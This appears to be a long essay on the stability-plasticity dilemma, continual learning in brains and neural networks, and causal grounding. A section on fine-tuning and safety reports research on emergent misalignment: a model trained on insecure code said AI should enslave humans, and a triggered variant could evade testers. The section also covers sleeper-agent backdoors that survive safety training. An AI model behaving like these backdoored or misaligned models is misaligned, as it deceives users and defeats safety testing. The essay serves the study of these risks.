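Memories that share connections can damage one another, whatever the learning rule. Stephen Grossberg, a computational neuroscientist, calls this the *stability-plasticity dilemma*. In *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, he asks how brains can learn quickly without forgetting useful memories just as quickly. He explains in *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* that he prefers this name to "catastrophic forgetting" because it covers the need for fast learning as well as lasting memory. A network that never changed would forget nothing, but it couldn't learn.

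Grossberg's answer, adaptive resonance theory, dates from 1976. A stored category sends an expectation back to the neurons that process the input, and the category changes only if the input matches that expectation well enough. An input that matches no category can start a new one without changing the old ones. Grossberg says the theory solves the dilemma, but it has not replaced backpropagation for training large networks.

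Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, complain that researchers mostly study excessive plasticity and excessive stability in separate fields. This is unfortunate because an easy fix for one often causes the other.

### How brains may protect old memories

A learning system can protect memories by making only selected changes permanent. According to the synaptic tagging-and-capture hypothesis, which Gerstner and colleagues also review, joint activity tags a synapse for about an hour. The synapse keeps its new strength for longer only if a further signal, such as dopamine, triggers the production of stabilising proteins. Because dopamine often accompanies reward or novelty, this would favour changes that seemed important at the time, though they may not be useful later.

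According to the theory of *complementary learning systems*, the hippocampus and the cortex learn in different ways. The hippocampus stores each event quickly and uses few neurons for each memory, so memories rarely overlap. The cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which capture what many events have in common. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* describes how the hippocampus replays recent events during sleep, so that the cortex gradually learns them.

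Suppose someone who knows that birds fly meets a penguin. A large, immediate change to the connections that represent birds might also damage what the person knows about robins. Small changes, mixed with reminders of other birds, let the cortex learn that penguins don't fly without losing the knowledge that most birds do. Meanwhile the hippocampus holds the memory of the penguin, so the person doesn't have to wait weeks to remember it.

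Dividing the work eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it. *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks* argues that a large, stable long-term store only delays catastrophic forgetting, because the store eventually fills up unless its learning rule lets it forget as steadily as it learns.

The evidence that replay helps memory is fairly good. Replay often coincides with ripples, which are brief bursts of fast, synchronised activity in the hippocampus. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that interrupting ripples while rodents sleep after training impairs their spatial memory. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* describes a smaller experiment, in which interrupting ripples during sleep or rest interfered with four rats' unusually fast learning of new associations. But the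 title of *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* indicates that replay can also happen outside ripples, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of replay.

They also mainly test whether animals retain or build on what they have just learned. To solve the dilemma, replay must also protect *older* memories from new ones, and much of the support for that comes from computer models. In the model in *Cholinergic modulation of neural networks supports sequential and complementary roles*, non-REM sleep enlarges memory traces and REM sleep then keeps them apart, which may prevent new memories from overwriting old ones.

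### Forgetting is different from losing the ability to learn

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline, after long training, in a network's ability to learn anything new. The two are easy to confuse because both appear when a network learns tasks in sequence, and both lead to bad scores.

Imagine a network that reaches 90% accuracy on task A and then trains on task B, which an untrained network could also learn to 90%. The results might look like this:

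| Failure | Task A afterwards | Task B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 20% | 90% |
| Loss of plasticity | 90% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Researchers have to retest task A to detect forgetting. A low score on task B might only mean that B is hard, so they have to compare it with a fresh network's score to detect loss of plasticity.

Forgetting and loss of plasticity also have different causes. When a network trains only on task B, the loss doesn't measure performance on task A, so gradient descent will change a weight if that improves B, even if A depends on that weight. Plasticity can decline when neurons output zero for every input. The slope of such a neuron may also be zero, and then gradient descent can't change its incoming weights.

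*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports that language models trained on one task by reinforcement learning alone scored near 0% on a second task even after training on it. Models whose training adjusted their prompts as well as their weights learned the second task effectively. The first group's failure to learn a new task suggests that they had lost plasticity.

A crude remedy for either forgetting or loss of plasticity causes the other. Freezing every weight prevents forgetting, but the network can no longer learn. Resetting every weight to a random value restores plasticity but erases everything the network had learned.

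### Is learning from a prompt plasticity?

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, but it can still learn from its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. For example, if a user supplies a few invented words with their meanings, the model can translate a new sentence that uses them.

The best argument for counting it as plasticity comes from the mathematics of attention. For each token, an attention layer computes a key $k$, which other tokens can match, and a value $v$, which holds the information to pass on. The current token also has a query $q$. In a simplified layer, the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query:

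$$y = \sum_t v_t\,(k_t \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_t v_t k_t^{\top}\Big)q = Wq.$$

Irie and Gershman explain that this layer is equivalent to a small network that adds $v_t k_t^{\top}$ to its weight matrix $W$ at every token. This update is Hebbian, with the key as the input and the value as the output. If the key (1, 0) is paired with the value 5 and the key (0, 1) with the value 7, then $W$ becomes (5, 7), and the query (0, 1) retrieves 7.

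Besides looking things up, such a layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in its input. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues in which the permanent weights make the layer do this. They suggest comparing ordinary training with evolution, which shaped the brain's ability to learn, and comparing the rapid changes to $W$ with learning in the brain.

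The equivalence doesn't hold for a standard transformer. Its attention layers turn the matches into proportions with the same exponential formula that a router uses for experts, so the sum no longer reduces to one matrix of fixed size. The model instead keeps a growing list of keys and values, and its connections don't change. The list has a maximum length, and each new conversation starts with an empty one. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) gives a transformer connections that change as it reads, but they return to zero at the start of each new sequence.

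If plasticity means lasting change in connections, in-context learning is learning without plasticity. It is closer to keeping a phone number in mind than to memorising it. Many changes at synapses fade too, but the brain can make some of them permanent, while a prompt has no lasting effect on the model unless someone trains on it.

A model that writes notes to an external file is a harder case, because the notes can last for years. *Learning, Fast and Slow* counts prompts and other editable text as "fast weights", alongside the network's slow weights. A user may be unable to tell a model that has written down their preferences from one that has learned them through training. If the file counts as part of the system, then experience has made a lasting change to the system.

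The network's connections are still the same, though. A person with amnesia who keeps a diary can look up what happened yesterday but still doesn't remember it. Notes affect the model only when it retrieves them, they take up space in its prompt, and some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to write down. It seems better to describe this as lasting adaptation without plasticity in the network.

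Notes also avoid part of the stability-plasticity dilemma, because adding one doesn't damage the others. A person can read or delete any note. But a long file makes the right note harder to find, and an outdated note can mislead the model. Developers have to change the weights to teach skills that notes can't convey, which brings back the risk of forgetting and loss of plasticity.

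## Networks that keep learning, and what becomes of their abilities and values

A network can keep an old ability while it learns a new one if training spares the weights that the old ability depends on. Brains seem to do something similar. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months while it learns other things. If experimenters selectively erase that growth, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues modeled *elastic weight consolidation* on these findings in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016).

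Once the network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task. It then trains on task B with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Each term acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value, with $F_i$ as the spring's stiffness. $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum measures how steeply task A's loss curves upwards as the weight moves. It can be computed using backpropagation alone, so the method takes little computation even for large networks.

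Suppose a single weight θ has the old value 1, the loss on task B is ½(θ − 3)², and λ = 1. Training on task B alone would move the weight to 3. With the spring, the weight settles where the slopes of the task B loss and the spring's penalty cancel, at $\theta = (3+F)/(1+F)$. If $F$ measures the curvature of task A's loss exactly, that loss rises by ½F(θ − 1)².

| Importance F | Weight settles at | Remaining loss on B | Harm to A | Harm to A without the spring |
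|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 8.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

When the weight is important, the spring prevents nearly all the harm but leaves task B badly learned. A real network can often avoid this by using its many other weights to learn task B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Springs of equal stiffness on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn new tasks. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the new tasks and remembered the earlier ones. The equal springs are a good control because they show that the estimates of importance contribute to this result.

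The researchers also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, with a maximum score of 1 per game. With ordinary training its total score stayed below 1, but with the springs it learned to play several games. The springs were not its only help, because it also had a component that recognised which game it was playing and a separate store of recent experience for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same title, repeated the digit experiments and again found much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

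### Replay and extra modules

Another remedy is *replay*, which mixes examples from old tasks into the training for a new one. The loss then measures performance on the old tasks too, so gradient descent optimizes for them as well. Replay serves roughly the same purpose as the replay of memories in the hippocampus, although engineers usually store the examples exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the number of stored examples has to keep growing.

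A network can also get new weights for each task while the old ones stay frozen. In language models the new weights are often a *LoRA* module, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, thin matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 add 16,000 trainable weights, compared with a million in the original. Training so few weights limits the damage to earlier abilities, but also how much the module can learn. Salatiello cites simulations by Ellefsen and colleagues (2015) in which networks that developed modules under pressure to keep connections short forgot less.

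Replay has held up best of the three in recent comparisons, though not in every one. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. For the largest model, with 6 billion weights, the average loss across the three languages after training was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. In the two smaller models with published figures for new learning, replay also lowered the loss on each language just after the model had learned it, so protecting the earlier languages did not make the models worse at the new one.

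*SuRe* (2025) argues that researchers underrate even simple replay. On a long series of tasks, the older language model T5 reached 69.1% accuracy when it replayed randomly chosen examples, and 72.1% when it favoured surprising ones. On a shorter series, the difference was only 0.3 points.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) compared all three approaches on modern language models. In one setting, elastic weight consolidation scored 0.477 overall, added modules scored 0.509, and a method that replays stored internal activity and also protects selected features scored highest, at 0.620. Because that method combines two techniques, its score doesn't show how well replay would work alone. In another setting, with a model from the Gemma family, added modules did best.

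The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar ranking in practice. Researchers working on language models mostly use replay and added modules. They make the least use of penalties such as elastic weight consolidation, the method that copies the synapse most directly, because penalties are hard to tune and can be unstable. But penalties remain useful alongside replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines the two, penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities instead of its weights.

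### Networks that stop learning

None of these comparisons shows whether a network can keep learning indefinitely. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this with thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The network was trained on 600 images of each kind and tested on 100 others of each before moving on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling scores meant the network was getting worse at learning.

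The networks reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, all of them had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

In another test, Dohare and colleagues trained an image network on five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. They kept training it on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain any loss of accuracy. At first the network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end it was 5% less accurate. A simulated four-legged robot improved at walking for about 3 million time steps, but then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, even though its environment had not changed.

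Many of the neurons in these networks had gone almost silent or had come to duplicate one another. To keep them useful, Dohare and colleagues devised *continual backpropagation*, which trains the network as usual but keeps replacing the neurons that contribute least. The usefulness $u_i$ of neuron $i$ is a running average:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is its output and the $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. A neuron scores low if it is usually quiet or if later neurons hardly listen to it. The algorithm gives the lowest scorer new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the newcomer doesn't disturb what the network already does. It also protects the neuron for a while, since a newcomer with no outgoing connections would otherwise be the next to go. In a layer of 512 neurons, it replaced about one every 200 updates.

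Continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity in the image tests and largely removed it in the walking tests, where the researchers combined it with a mild penalty on large weights. They conclude that lasting plasticity requires a continual supply of randomness. I think their results are less clear than that. On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation did better than the penalty on large weights, but the penalty alone, with no added randomness, still let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks.

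Dohare and colleagues trace their method to a tradition of generating and testing features that began with a computer program in 1959. They compare it to evolution, and brains also form and eliminate connections, but biology seems to be an analogy for the algorithm rather than its source.

### Do language models lose plasticity too?

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, one language after another, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, to see how quickly it learned, and then discarded the copy.

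At first, more training usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually it made it harder, and smaller models reached this turning point sooner. The researchers fitted the formula

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of the model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion weights should reach it after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion.

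These predictions fit the findings of Springer and colleagues (2025) that models with a billion weights performed worse after fine-tuning if they were originally trained on more than about 2 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion weights would reach the turning point after about 80 trillion tokens, although this extrapolates to a model 300 times larger than any in the experiment.

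The effect was also much milder than in Dohare and colleagues' tests. The model with 27 million weights had to train on 320 billion tokens before it learned Vietnamese less efficiently than it had after the first cycle. The decline also appeared in three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together, so changing languages was not necessary for it.

The cause of this decline is unclear. Weights grew and some neurons went quiet, but neither change matched the decline in every model. In the model with 12 million weights, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though the number of quiet neurons had stopped rising. Replacing quiet neurons may therefore not be enough to keep language models learning well, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test whether it helps.

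### Weights that change while a model is in use

Continual backpropagation changes how a network trains. Other researchers have tried to make a network's weights change usefully while it is doing its job. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, gave each connection a fixed part and a changeable part:

$$\text{strength} = w + \alpha H, \qquad H \leftarrow (1-\eta)H + \eta\,x\,y.$$

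The changeable part follows Hebb's rule, with $x$ and $y$ the activity at the two ends of the connection. Backpropagation sets both $w$ and $\alpha$, which determines how plastic the connection is, so training in effect makes connections plastic where that is useful. A network with more than 2 million trainable values learned to memorise new photographs and complete them from a part, while comparable recurrent networks without plasticity failed. The changes lasted only one episode, after which $H$ was reset to zero.

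*Test-time training* uses gradient descent instead of Hebb's rule. A language model can train on a long document as it reads, predicting each token, comparing the prediction with the actual token and updating its weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3 billion weights whose attention layers cover only about the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers, and these weights then carry information about the earlier text.

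In small experiments by Tandon and colleagues, updating an ordinary model in this way helped only slightly. They therefore trained the starting weights to predict well after the updates. With 128,000 tokens of text, this model predicted slightly better than a standard transformer of the same size trained on the same 164 billion tokens, and ran 2.7 times as fast. The researchers paired each changeable component with a frozen one to protect what the model knew before reading the text. This is a small-scale version of giving stability and plasticity to different modules.

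*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) extends the idea to many speeds of change. It compares today's language models to people with amnesia who remember the distant past and the present but can't form new long-term memories. In the paper's model, Hope, some components update often and adapt quickly, while others update rarely and retain information longer.

Hope, with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0% across a set of language and common-sense tests. A standard transformer with the same size and training data averaged 53.4%, and Titans, the model on which Hope builds, averaged 56.8%. But the transformer was still clearly better at finding details in a text, scoring 67.3% on one such test, compared with 41.9% for Hope.

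Behrouz and colleagues also converted 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models so that their weights update at several speeds. On three series of text-classification tasks, these models beat both elastic weight consolidation and Llama models that had the same extra training but kept their original design.

The paper relates its range of speeds to brain waves. I find the comparison loose, because the frequency of a brain wave describes how fast activity rises and falls, not how often synapses change. The range of speeds also played a fairly small role in the researchers' ablation. Removing it lowered Hope's reasoning score by 0.8 points, while removing one of the parts that let the model adjust its own learning lowered the score by 3.0 points.

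*Sparse memory fine-tuning* limits how many weights can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a million memory slots, of which each token uses a few dozen at a time. When the model learns something new, only the slots that are unusually relevant to it may change. The score for each slot is

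$$\text{share of current use} \times \ln\frac{\text{background batches} + 1}{\text{background batches that use the slot} + 1}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 batches of background text. A slot that accounts for 5% of current use and appears in nine of those batches scores 0.05 × ln(1001/10) ≈ 0.23. A slot that accounts for 10% of current use but appears in 999 of them scores about 0.0001. This second slot probably has a general function, such as handling grammar, so the method leaves it unchanged.

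The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in a row by changing at most 500 slots per step. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA. Choosing the slots by current use alone, without the comparison with background text, led to about as much learning but more forgetting. Lin and colleagues did not test replay, although it does well elsewhere. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the same kind of memory to models that have finished their main training, and also reports little forgetting.

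In the most ambitious of these designs, the model writes its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write out its implications, and train on them. They then rewarded the model for writing training data that improved its answers to questions about the passage without the text in front of it. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's training data worked better than data written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

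Zweiger and colleagues also had a model with a billion weights choose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing, and 0% when it only saw examples in its prompt. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, though, and had selected ones that a model of this size could solve with suitable training.

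### A network that assembles its own learning machinery

Each of these systems still relies on backpropagation or on a learning rule that an engineer wrote into a fixed circuit. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, an MIT study published in *PNAS* in October 2026, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) asked how a brain could build such a circuit.

Their network has one stream of neurons that carries information up from the input and another that carries errors back down. Random connections link the streams. Their signals determine how a neuron's synapses change but don't make the neuron fire. A synapse in the upward stream changes in proportion to its own input and to the teaching signal its target neuron receives from the downward stream. Unused synapses gradually weaken.

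Backpropagation requires forward and backward connections to match, and here part of that match forms by itself. The connections from the upward stream to the downward one, and those in the opposite direction, both change in proportion to the product of the activity at their two ends. If their learning rates are equal, each step adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them shrinks as all connections gradually weaken. If connections lose 1% of their strength per step, 37% of the original difference remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

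Liao and colleagues compared the network with ordinary backpropagation on seven sets of images, and the network did better on six, usually by a small margin. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it scored 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for an older method with fixed random feedback. When only the upward connections could change, accuracy dropped to about 40%, roughly the level of a linear model.

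The comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks. The networks were small and simple, and they scored about 50% on CIFAR-10, which is very poor by modern standards. The method also worked best when the downward stream had five to eight times as many connections as the upward one, and backpropagation doesn't need those extra connections.

A more serious obstacle, which Huh (2026) describes in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, is that the learning rules don't guarantee that the upward and downward pathways will match as a whole. Small mismatches build up as errors travel back through more layers, and in one example with four hidden layers, training broke down. Huh also notes that nobody has directly shown that the cortex contains connections that guide learning in their targets without making them fire.

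The network therefore builds much of its learning machinery but not all of it, since the researchers supplied the two streams, the rules and the error signal. Their aim was to explain brains. According to *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026), Liao accepts that current AI already works very well, but wants to know how simple rules could let a brain organise itself.

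### What deployed models do

Most language models in use in 2026 still have frozen weights, which developers change only before releasing a new version. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still described continual learning as something that could spare coding agents their long prompts and keep a model's knowledge up to date. Developers can easily use replay for these updates because they have the old data, though Lin and colleagues point out that replay becomes harder to manage as models go through more rounds of training.

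### When training on one thing changes a model's values

Even models that don't learn in use are often fine-tuned. For example, a company may train a finished assistant further on the company's documents. The new data can make the model forget earlier safety training, just as learning a second task can make a network forget the first.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 6% to about 32%. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the share rose from under 1% to about 16%. Mixing safety examples into the new data, a form of replay, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

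A stranger effect is *emergent misalignment*, described in a paper of that name by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with programs that contain security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6%, and the effect was generally weaker in the open models they tested.

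In the control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment. The character implied by secretly handing it over seems to matter. The misaligned model also refused harmful requests much more often than a model fine-tuned to comply with them.

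GPT-4o kept much of its safety training but learned a broader lesson than the examples required, so simple forgetting doesn't explain this pattern. Elastic weight consolidation and replay are designed to prevent forgetting, and it isn't obvious that they would also prevent a lesson from spreading this way.

### Does learning make a safety test expire?

A safety test covers one set of weights, and a model that keeps learning after its release no longer has those weights. A busy office could easily supply 6,000 examples for it to learn from in a few weeks, and nobody would check them as carefully as a developer checks training data. If each customer's copy learned separately, there would soon be too many different models to test.

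Frozen models also behave differently depending on their prompts and notes, but someone can restore the tested model by deleting the notes and starting a new conversation.

A developer might try to keep the test valid by letting only a few weights change, as in sparse memory fine-tuning. This preserves knowledge fairly well, but a small change in the weights can still change behavior a lot. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA module.

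Retesting the model regularly would catch many problems, but not all. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, this version almost never gave misaligned answers, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have passed it.

Defenders of continual learning can reply that a system able to learn can also be corrected, and there is good evidence for this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored a misaligned model to good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

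Correction doesn't always work. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Loss of plasticity could also make correction harder, if models that have trained for very long respond less well to fine-tuning.

I also think the reply mostly supports plasticity in the laboratory. Developers can already correct a frozen model by retraining it, testing the result and releasing a new version. Learning in use would make corrections faster, but it would let in mistakes and manipulation just as quickly, and the people the model learned from would often not be responsible for safety. A self-adapting model would even write some of its own training data. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*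 (2026), such systems can currently choose only their training data and a few settings, although in principle they could rewrite any part of themselves. Developers can at least read the data before the model trains on it.

They can also save the weights that passed the test and go back to them, which no brain can do. Going back would reliably undo a bad lesson, but the model would also lose everything useful it had learned since those weights were saved.

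## What causal grounding means

Plasticity lets a network change with experience, but it does not determine whether the network learns that two things tend to occur together or that one causes the other. Causal grounding concerns this difference, which matters when the network has to act. It is the least settled of the four features and has no standard definition or test. It combines two older ideas, grounding and causal knowledge, which researchers mostly developed separately.

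Grounding is how a symbol gets its meaning from something other than more symbols. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a suitably organised system for manipulating symbols has everything that general intelligence requires. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts how the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad challenged this idea in 1990 by comparing such a system to a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese could look up word after word without learning what any of them means, because the definitions make sense only to readers who already know some of the words.

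*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution as connecting a basic set of symbols to the senses and building the rest by combining them. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and then recognise a zebra at first sight.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticised only symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols, and hoped that neural networks would supply the missing connection to the senses. A language model is an awkward case because it is a neural network trained on symbols. Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) examines versions by Luciano Floridi and Luc Steels before proposing another.

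A system that names the objects in front of a camera partly meets Harnad's demand. But it may lack the causal knowledge to predict what would happen if someone moved one of those objects.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The first, seeing, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. The second, doing, concerns what would happen if we intervened to set a variable from outside. The third, imagining, concerns how a case with a known outcome would have turned out if something had been different.

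Suppose that air pressure is low on 30% of days, that low pressure always brings a storm, and that storms never come otherwise. A barometer reads low on 90% of the low-pressure days and, by mistake, on 10% of the rest. Out of 100 days, it reads low on 27 stormy days and 7 calm ones, so for someone who sees a low reading the chance of a storm is

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{27}{27+7} \approx 0.79.$$

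If someone forces the needle down with a finger, the weather doesn't change:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.30.$$

The $do$ is Pearl's notation for an intervention.

Imagining can give another answer. Suppose a storm came today, and someone asks whether it would still have come if they had forced the needle *up* this morning. It certainly would have, because the storm shows that the pressure was low. If we don't know how the day turned out, the chance of a storm is 0.30 after forcing the needle up, but only 3 in 66, or about 0.05, after seeing a high reading.

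Records of readings and storms can't show which of these answers is right. If needles caused storms, the records could look the same, but forcing the needle down would bring a storm 79% of the time. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that purely observational data cannot determine causal facts without added causal assumptions. An experimenter could find out which answer is right by holding the needle down for a month.

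A system has causal grounding to the extent that its internal states refer to things in the world and carry information about what interventions on those things would change. The camera system might have the reference without the causal information. A diagram with an arrow from X to Y might represent a causal relation correctly, but its letters don't refer to anything until someone specifies what they stand for, for example that X is air pressure.

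This definition doesn't say how a system must acquire the knowledge, but many advocates of brain-inspired AI think the system has to act to get it. Rao and colleagues imagine sending a language model to buy ripe avocados. The model can write that an avocado is soft, but it has never pressed one and felt it give, so they think its understanding of "soft" is superficial.

### Kittens, children and electric fish

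The best-known evidence that acting matters is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along, so both saw much the same scene go past. The experimenters then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but the kittens that had been pulled along showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

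*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which kittens used one eye while moving by themselves and the other while being carried. They later passed the cliff test with the first eye but failed it with the other. A kitten that was just afraid to move would have failed with both.

However, the passengers may just have been bored. Another team gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others set a go-cart moving by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to judge depth without walking, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to hold their attention did not. The kittens watching toy cars didn't control them, so acting on the scene may not be necessary, although these kittens could still move their heads.

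*Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions another possibility, that the passengers saw just what the walkers saw but had no practice at linking it to their own movements. Held's work with people fits this reading. People wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways adjusted if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, even one they controlled themselves. However, some other researchers found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found adjustment with no movement at all. Acting probably helps, but the kittens don't show that it is necessary, and avoiding a cliff is a rather indirect test of causal knowledge.

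Experiments with children test causal knowledge more directly. In 2000, Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the *blicket detector*, a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. In a 2001 study by Gopnik, Sobel and others, block A set off the machine, block B alone did nothing, and the two together set it off twice. Three- and four-year-olds mostly said that only A was a blicket, even though the machine had played two of the three times B was on it. When both blocks were on the machine and an experimenter asked the children to make it stop, they tended to take off A. They had never seen anyone stop it that way, so they had worked out the effect of a new intervention.

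Children also design simple experiments. In 2011 Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz showed some preschoolers that every bead in a set activated the machine, and showed others that only some did. They then gave each child two beads snapped together. Children who had seen that some beads didn't work were much more likely to pull the pair apart and test each bead separately. When the beads were glued together, some children held the pair so that only one bead touched the machine.

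Researchers disagree about what goes on in the child's mind. A child who had only formed a stronger association between A and the music might also choose A, and some researchers have proposed associative explanations for many of the blicket results. The bead tests are harder to explain that way, because the children produced evidence that nobody had shown them. But an adult had usually told them that blickets *make* the machine go, so part of their causal knowledge came from words.

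A brain also needs to know which changes it caused itself. Someone who forces a barometer's needle down and then forgets doing so will expect a storm. Brains avoid this kind of mistake with *corollary discharges*, signals that carry information about a movement command to the brain's sensory areas. *A primer on corollary discharges* explains that these signals let sensory areas predict the sensations the movement will cause. The world seems to stay still when people move their eyes normally, but it seems to jump when they gently push on the side of one eye, because that movement has no matching command.

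Corollary discharges occur in nematode worms and crickets as well as in people, so an animal doesn't need a large brain to have this much causal information. In simple animals they mainly filter out sensations and stop reflexes. Mormyrid fish have a more flexible version. They emit electric pulses that would otherwise interfere with their sense of other electric fields, and *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how their brains use a "negative image" to cancel what they expect to sense. The image changes if the results of the pulse change, so the fish keeps learning what its own action does.

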